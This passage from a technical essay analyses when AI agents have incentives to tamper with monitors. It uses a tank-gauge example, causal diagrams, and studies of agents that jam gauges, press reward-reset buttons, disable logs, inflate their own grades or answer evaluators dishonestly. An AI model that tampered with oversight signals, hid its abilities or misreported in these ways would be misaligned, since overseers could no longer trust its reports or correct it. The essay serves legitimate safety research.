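The bound applies to commands chosen at random, as the engineer chose them, but an agent that wants to jam the gauge won't choose that way. Suppose one command on a list of 1,000 always jams the gauge. An agent that knows the command can jam the gauge whenever it likes. A random trial has a 0.001 chance of picking that command, so 3,000 trials miss it about 5% of the time. If the list has 10,000 commands, 3,000 trials miss it 74% of the time.

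The engineer could instead try each of the 1,000 commands three times. This would certainly find any command that always jams the gauge, but would give little evidence about one that jams it only sometimes. If a command doesn't jam the gauge in three trials, the engineer can conclude only that it jams the gauge at most 63% of the time, at the same confidence level.

Combinations of commands are even harder to test. Ten commands in sequences of six make a million possible sequences, and 3,000 trials cover at most 0.3% of them. The trials provide no bound for the untried sequences, or for any command missing from the list, unless the engineer has reason to think they behave like the ones tried.

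Three other details affect what the trials mean.

- **How the engineer checks the gauge.** Without a reference pressure, the engineer might compare the reading with the tank's true state. A jammed gauge shows "safe", which is correct half the time when nobody has vented the tank. The check then misses half of all jams, and the bound doubles to about 0.2%.
- **Whether the circumstances vary.** If the hatch is closed all afternoon, 3,000 trials that afternoon provide only one observation of the hatch.
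- **Which variable the engineer changes.** Random commands can reveal a route from D to C. To learn whether C affects the utility, someone has to change the gauge's condition while the command stays the same, as with Carey's pair.

Instead of relying on random choice, an engineer can also train a second agent on a test rig to search for ways to jam the gauge, rewarding it when it succeeds. If it jams the gauge, the arrow exists. If it fails, the engineer has no figure like 0.1% to report, but knows that an agent of that ability didn't find a way despite being trained to. This is weaker evidence about an operator more capable than the second agent.

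### Asking the agent

A capable agent may know about arrows that the engineers have missed, so the engineers could ask it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser range data to a human. Both receive the same data, but only the drone can interpret it, so it may know the shapes of nearby objects much better than the human does.

Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding an agent for correct answers to questions the engineers can check can't guarantee honesty if the feedback depends only on what the agent does, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that reports what it believes can earn the same rewards throughout training as one that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true.

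The difference matters most when the diagram is missing an arrow. Suppose the engineers wrongly believe that no command affects the gauge. They would mark "no effect" as correct, so the second agent answers "no effect", even if it knows which command jams the gauge. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an agent, but the engineers can't tell from the answers which kind they have.

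### Recovering a model from behaviour

An agent's choices may reveal information it would not report. Suppose the tank has a sealed gauge, and a jam command defeats it with a probability q that the engineer does not know. Venting carries a penalty of 0.5, so waiting and venting both earn 0.5, and jamming carries a penalty of c. Jamming then earns 0.5 + 0.5q − c, so an optimal operator that knows q jams whenever c is less than 0.5q. The engineer can ask the operator what it would do at different values of c and note where its answer changes. If it changes at c = 0.05, then q is 0.1.

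Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They vary the environment rather than the costs. The experimenter tells the agent about an intervention, such as one that fixes a variable some fraction of the time, and finds the fraction at which the agent's best decision changes. If the agent chooses optimally under every such change, then for almost all decision problems its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when one variable changes another's spread but never its average.

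Richens and Everitt's result has a serious gap for tampering. To simplify the proofs, they assume that the decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment. This rules out every path of the form D → C → M → U, so the path test would find nothing to mark in any problem the theorem covers. They expected that others could remove the restriction. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the theorem for agents whose actions change their surroundings, with an algorithm that can also use causal knowledge the experimenter already has. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), uses the example of a self-driving car that changes the traffic around it to explain why this matters.

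The recovered graph may also leave out weak causal relations, because Richens and Everitt recover only an approximate model when the agent is nearly optimal. In the tank, suppose q is 1%. Even if jamming were free, it would gain the operator only 0.005. An operator that tolerates losses of 0.005 might never jam, and the recovered graph would then have no arrow from D to C. For an engineer relying on a "no path" result, an extra arrow would be a safer error than a missing one.

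The engineer also can't easily confirm that the agent is nearly optimal, because that means comparing its choices with the best ones available, and finding those requires a correct model of the tank. An operator that hid its ability to jam the gauge would look optimal to an engineer whose model lacked the arrow.

### World models in general agents

Related work changes the agent's goals instead of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. They prove that if such an agent is sufficiently competent, the probability of each change of state after each action can be derived from its policy.

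In this method, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both succeed. For the sealed gauge, both goals might involve sending the jam command many times. One succeeds if the command works at most k times, and the other if it works more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The experimenter raises k until the agent switches goals, which shows roughly how often the command works.

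If the true probability of a change is P and the agent's success rate on every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a jam command works 1% of the time and the agent is perfect (δ = 0). Goals of 101 steps then give an error bound of about 0.014, which is larger than the true probability of 0.01, so the estimate could be zero. To reduce the bound to 0.001, the agent would have to handle goals of about 20,000 steps. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one limited to shorter goals, may never need to learn about rare transitions.

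They also tested a simpler version of the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered models. Even so, the models' average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. That is encouraging for planning, but a tampering analysis depends on one particular transition, where the error can be large even if the average is low.

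The theorem doesn't help with agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. This may limit the method for systems trained one step at a time to remove a tampering incentive, although the approval they are trained on can carry information about later consequences.

It also does not determine the direction of arrows between variables that change in the same step. If the log and the display always change together, almost any set of transition probabilities fits either direction, which is the ambiguity in Carey's second pair. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

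The original theorem assumes an agent that sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

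Most deployed systems pursue a narrower range of goals, so their behaviour reveals less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers policies that are optimal for a single reward and measures how much information they hold about their environment, which is only part of what there is to know about it. In setting 2 of the tank example, jamming earns 0.5 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, while venting earns 0.6. The operator vents either way, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it could jam the gauge.

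Carey adds that real systems don't respond well to every possible change, so they may not have a full causal model to recover. What they do know may be spread across millions of weights. The 2024 theorem also recovers only the effects of interventions. That is enough for the path test, which needs only the arrows. But the size of a control incentive depends on a nested counterfactual, and Carey sees less reason to expect agents to know the answers to nested counterfactuals.

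The algorithms are also still idealised. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, notes that the 2024 method assumes unlimited queries with exact answers. It is still an open problem how many experiments an engineer would need when each one returns a single sampled action, and the overview suggests starting with diagrams of two variables. It also stresses that the theorem shows what model the agent's behaviour implies, but not whether or how the agent represents that model internally.

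### Combining the evidence

Each source can miss arrows that another finds, so an engineer should draw an arrow if any source suggests it. A model recovered from the agent can help find arrows the other sources miss. When the operator's choices make sense only if it can jam the gauge, the engineer has a reason to look for a route by which it could do so, even if the design documents show none. Choices that suggest no such route are not enough to justify leaving the arrow out.

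For a gauge on its own stand, the grounds might look like this.

| Arrow left out | Main evidence | How the arrow might exist anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the operator's commands to the gauge | Separate mounting, wiring and power; a trial of every command | A sequence of commands nobody tried |
| From the tank's pressure to the gauge | Tests of the gauge at high pressure | Pressure above the tested range |
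| From the log to the display | The display's program code | A restart mode that the engineer overlooked |
| From the operator's policy to the inspector | A fixed inspection schedule | An inspector who hears about earlier shifts and changes the schedule |

Each entry in the last column suggests either another test or a change to the tank. The engineer could limit how many commands the operator may send in a row, fit a valve that keeps the pressure within the tested range, or remove the restart mode. Changing the tank is often better, because the engineer can then rely on a claim about one valve or program instead of a claim about everything the operator might do.

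## From optimal policies to trained systems

A proof that the operator gains nothing by jamming the gauge is useful only if the operator pursues the utility in the diagram, whereas a proof that it can't access the gauge is useful whatever its goal. Engineers can't set that goal directly. They choose a reward, train the system, and then have to infer what goal it has.

### Three ways the prediction can fail

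The diagram's utility node and arrows stand in for three separate things. The training objective is the number that the training code computes and the learning algorithm is designed to increase. The learned goal is the outcome that the trained system's choices serve, including in situations that did not come up in training. The system's beliefs are what it expects its actions to cause. If any of these differs from what the diagram shows, the operator may tamper when the diagram predicts it won't, or leave the gauge alone when the diagram predicts tampering.

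First, the training objective can differ from the utility in the diagram. An engineer might draw the utility as depending on the tank's true state because an inspector scores each training run. The diagram then has no path through the gauge. But if the inspector is away for a fraction r of the runs and the code uses the gauge reading instead, jamming earns 0.4 + 0.5r on average with the costs of setting 1. That is more than the 0.6 for venting once r exceeds 0.4. The reverse can also happen. If the diagram bases the reward on the reading, it predicts jamming. But if the code gives a score of zero whenever a tamper switch on the gauge trips, jamming earns −0.1 and the operator vents.

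The learned goal can differ from the training objective even if the code is correct. Suppose nobody could jam the training gauges, so the operator could only wait or vent, and the reading matched the tank in every run. An operator that learned to make the tank safe and one that learned to make the gauge show "safe" would both have vented and earned 0.6. Given a gauge that can be jammed, the first vents and the second jams it. Their training records are identical whether the designer rewarded the tank's state or the reading.

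Reinforcement learning experiments have produced this kind of mismatch. *The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses agents trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of them, the agents ignored it and kept running. Agents trained with coins in many places did go for the coin.

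The operator's behavior also depends on its beliefs. Suppose it pursues the reading and the gauge is sealed, so every attempt to jam it fails. An operator that believes jamming works with probability b expects to earn 0.4 + 0.5b from trying, so it tries whenever b is above 0.4. If the gauge isn't sealed but the operator puts b at 0.3, it vents, but it may start jamming once it learns more.

### One learner, two diagrams

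Even when the reward is clear, the analyst has to decide which part of the system to call the agent. In Christiano's Q-learning example, that choice determined whether there was a control incentive. The tank example shows what the engineer can miss as a result.

After long training on the tank in setting 1, a Q-learner's estimates of the reward are 0.5 for waiting, 0.6 for venting and 0.9 for jamming. The table compares the whole learner with the chooser, the part that only picks the action with the highest estimate.

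| | Whole learner as the agent | Only the chooser as the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | the reward | the estimate for the chosen action |
| Path from decision to utility | D → C → M → U, among others | D → estimate |
| Utility after jamming, with the gauge restored | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Control incentive on the gauge | yes | none |
| What happens to the gauge | the operator jams it | the operator jams it |

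Each calculation is correct for its own diagram. In the second diagram, the jammed gauge is a side effect of picking the largest number, but that number is 0.9 only because jamming the gauge earned 0.9 during training.

The difference shows if someone seals the gauge, so that jamming fails and earns 0.4 on average. Suppose the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, and every reward equals that average. After n failed attempts, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. It drops below 0.6 after the ninth attempt, and the learner switches to venting. A chooser with frozen estimates keeps trying to jam the gauge forever.

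Unlike the frozen chooser, the learner adapts to the effects of jamming. An engineer who analyses only the frozen chooser would find no control incentive and would miss why it jams the gauge.

### Finding the agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adaptation to formally define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

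Their method adds a mechanism variable for each variable in the graph, representing the rule or probabilities that produce it. In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. The mouse's decision rule therefore responds to the mechanism that places the cheese.

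The experimenters then cut connections to find out why the rule responds:

- A variable is a decision if its rule adapts to some other mechanism, but stops adapting once the variable no longer affects anything.
- A variable is a utility if the decision rule still responds to its mechanism after everything downstream has stopped responding to it.

The mouse's position fails the test for a utility because the mouse would have no reason to care how slippery the ice was if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese.

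The same method can distinguish the two operators that looked identical in training. Suppose they can only wait or vent, venting carries a penalty of 0.4, and they have time to adapt to each change.

| Change to the tank | Operator that pursues a "safe" reading | Operator that pursues a safe tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | vents | vents |
| Venting has no effect | waits | waits |
| The gauge always shows "safe" | waits | vents |
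| The gauge always shows "safe" and venting has no effect | waits | waits |

When the gauge is stuck on "safe", only the second operator's choice depends on whether venting works. So the second operator values the tank's state for its own sake, while the other values it only for its effect on the reading.

The weak point is how the operator learns about each change. If the experimenters retrain it after each change, the results show what the training process adapts to, which is closer to the training objective than to the goal of any one trained network. If they don't, the frozen network may behave the same way after every change. Kenton and colleagues accept that, on their definition, the reinforcement learning process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have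 built it differently had they known.

The method provably recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that the experimenters can set each mechanism to any function and that the agent chooses optimally after every change. As with recovering a world model from behaviour, an engineer can't easily confirm that the operator always chooses optimally.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also objects that nothing in the method determines which variables count as mechanisms, and analysts can draw the same causal model with or without them. In a version of the mouse example, the method finds an agent in one drawing but not in the other. The paper describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. The paper's own definition of goal-directedness uses ordinary causal models, without separate mechanism variables.

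### Intention

Researchers use intention to ask why a particular agent acted as it did. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined intention in causal models in 2018, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* revised their definition.

Suppose an agent follows policy π rather than an alternative π′. It intends the effect of π on a set of variables Y if guaranteeing that effect would make the alternative at least as good:

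E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{Y_π}],

where Y_π is the value that Y takes under π, and Y contains no more variables than the inequality needs. The probabilities and utility come from the agent's own model of the world.

In setting 1, the operator jams the gauge and earns 0.9. If the gauge were certain to be jammed anyway, the operator could wait and earn 1, so it intends to jam the gauge. In setting 3, it vents and earns 0.7. Even if the gauge were guaranteed to be as accurate as venting leaves it, waiting or jamming would still earn less than venting, so the operator doesn't intend to influence the gauge, despite its control incentive. It does intend to make the tank safe, because if the tank were guaranteed to be as safe as venting makes it, waiting would earn 0.9.

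The 2024 definition also specifies when an agent intends an outcome. In setting 1, the operator intends the jam only when the coin makes the tank unsafe, because an accurate gauge would otherwise show "safe" anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version could imply that an agent intends outcomes it cannot influence. For example, if a recommender system earns the most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, their definition implies that the system intends this outcome even if nothing it recommends can put anyone to sleep.

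The path test for intention needs a diagram of the agent's beliefs. Since beliefs are hard to inspect, *The Reasons that Agents Act* adds a test based on behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome, make sure the system knows it is guaranteed, and check whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the system intended the outcome. This test matches the original definition if the system responds optimally to every change and switches policies only when the switch strictly increases its utility.

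The researchers tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user emergency help. In a game where its goal was to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation once the user said it, but continued if the user said "apple".

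Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. But the added sentence, which was meant only to guarantee that the user had this knowledge, also named the explosive. GPT-4 may have recognised the text only then, or it may have put more weight on avoiding harm.

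These demonstrations used a few prompts, and the researchers treated a change in the answer's meaning as a change of policy. The same problem would arise with the tank, because telling the operator that its gauge is already jammed also tells it that jamming is possible.

### What learners did with a reset button

More recent experiments compare agents trained with and without a way to tamper. Ordinary learners often discover tampering when they gain from it, as they did in the camera grid. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) examines a case in which an agent gains only a little from tampering and nothing from giving up the task.

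The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Besides the reward for the task, they received a reward for relieving three artificial needs by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The needs started at 0.5 each, and this second reward was the fall in the sum of their squares, so the total relief in an episode could not exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it tampers with the input of the reward function.

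The optimal policy presses the button once or twice and still reaches the goal. On 200 sampled layouts, the best routes that reached the goal earned a total reward of at least 1.46, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Yet agents trained with PPO solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With the button, they earned about 0.7, less than half of what was available.

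The learners failed when measured by their own reward. In a simplified grid, the button was worth only 0.012 or 0.048 to an optimal agent, depending on how fast the needs grew. An engineer who calculated this incentive exactly would have expected one or two harmless presses.

It is less clear that the agents learned to tamper. Their choices stayed close to random, and a random policy would press the button on 14.3% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it on 6.1% or 9.6% of steps, depending on a training setting. Under the setting that gave 9.6%, agents whose button did nothing pressed it almost as often, on 8.1% of steps. When needs grew faster, agents with a working button pressed it on 27% and 19% of steps under the two settings. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted its pressing to the growth rate. One untested explanation is that random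 pressing already provides most of the available relief, so the agent has little incentive to seek the goal, which it rarely reaches.

Metoyer also varied the incentive while keeping the task fixed, by charging the agent for each press.

| Penalty per press | Optimal policy in the simplified grid | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | presses once | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
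| 0.01 | presses once | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | never presses | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | never presses | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The agents stopped failing once the penalty was high enough that an optimal agent wouldn't press the button at all. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low, with only about 3 of 20 runs solving the task. In the simplified grid, the optimal agent's threshold is 0.0114. But that grid leaves out one of the needs, and Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact threshold for the learners is unknown.

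In the follow-up *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an automated search to choose the extra reward. The selected reward helped agents learn the training tasks and one task that the search had never used. Metoyer then added a free reset button that had not existed during the search. The mean success rate over the whole of training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone scored 0.286, though with different random seeds.

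Metoyer publicly registered the prediction of a collapse before running the test, which makes the result more credible. But the test covers only one task, one reward and one learning algorithm, and pressing the button carried no penalty. Late in training, agents with a working button pressed it on 7.9% of steps, again below the random rate, while agents whose button did nothing pressed it on 0.004%. Part of this gap arises because the agents whose button did nothing had learned the task and acted decisively, while the others were still choosing almost at random.

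Learners can also adopt an exploit that leaves them worse off. In the earlier study, when the needs grew quickly and there was no reset button, many agents kept dropping and picking up the key to relieve one need while the other two stayed high. Nine such agents averaged −0.94 per episode, although reaching the goal would have earned at least 0.97 on every layout. An engineer who assumed an optimal policy would have ruled out this behaviour.

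### Varying the incentive for language models

There is less evidence on language models. Metoyer cites a 2025 study by Africa and Ting, which found that models gave themselves inflated grades when those grades determined their reward. Metoyer also cites Çağatan and Zhao (2026), who trained language model agents on text versions of small safety tests. Reinforcement learning locked the agents into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones. In one of those tests, the exploit also earned more of the reward that the agents were trained on, so choosing it could reflect either good optimisation or poor learning.

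*Incentive-Responsive Agents* varied the incentive while holding the tasks fixed. It reports 240 runs of two language models on 60 tasks with checkable results. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources the models received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But extra resources make a model more capable whatever its goal, and the experiment measured completed tasks rather than tampering. The null result also doesn't show that models ignore incentives, because the prompts described incentives without changing what the models received.

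A more direct test could use the software agent that can switch off its log. Two groups of agents would do the same task with the same tools, including the switch. For one group, reviewers would reject work if the log showed the forbidden shortcut. For the other, reviewers would never read the log, so no path would lead from the log to the reward. Agents in the second group might still switch the log off by accident or out of habit, and how often they did so would be the baseline that Metoyer's button shows is necessary. A higher rate in the first group would be evidence that the agents respond to the incentive.

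The agents would have to learn how reviewers use the log, from the prompt or from training under their own group's rules. If the researchers mention the log only to the first group, they repeat the mistake of the C-4 test, because the mention might lead an agent to look for the switch. Both groups should get the same description of the log and the switch, except for the sentence about how reviewers use the log.
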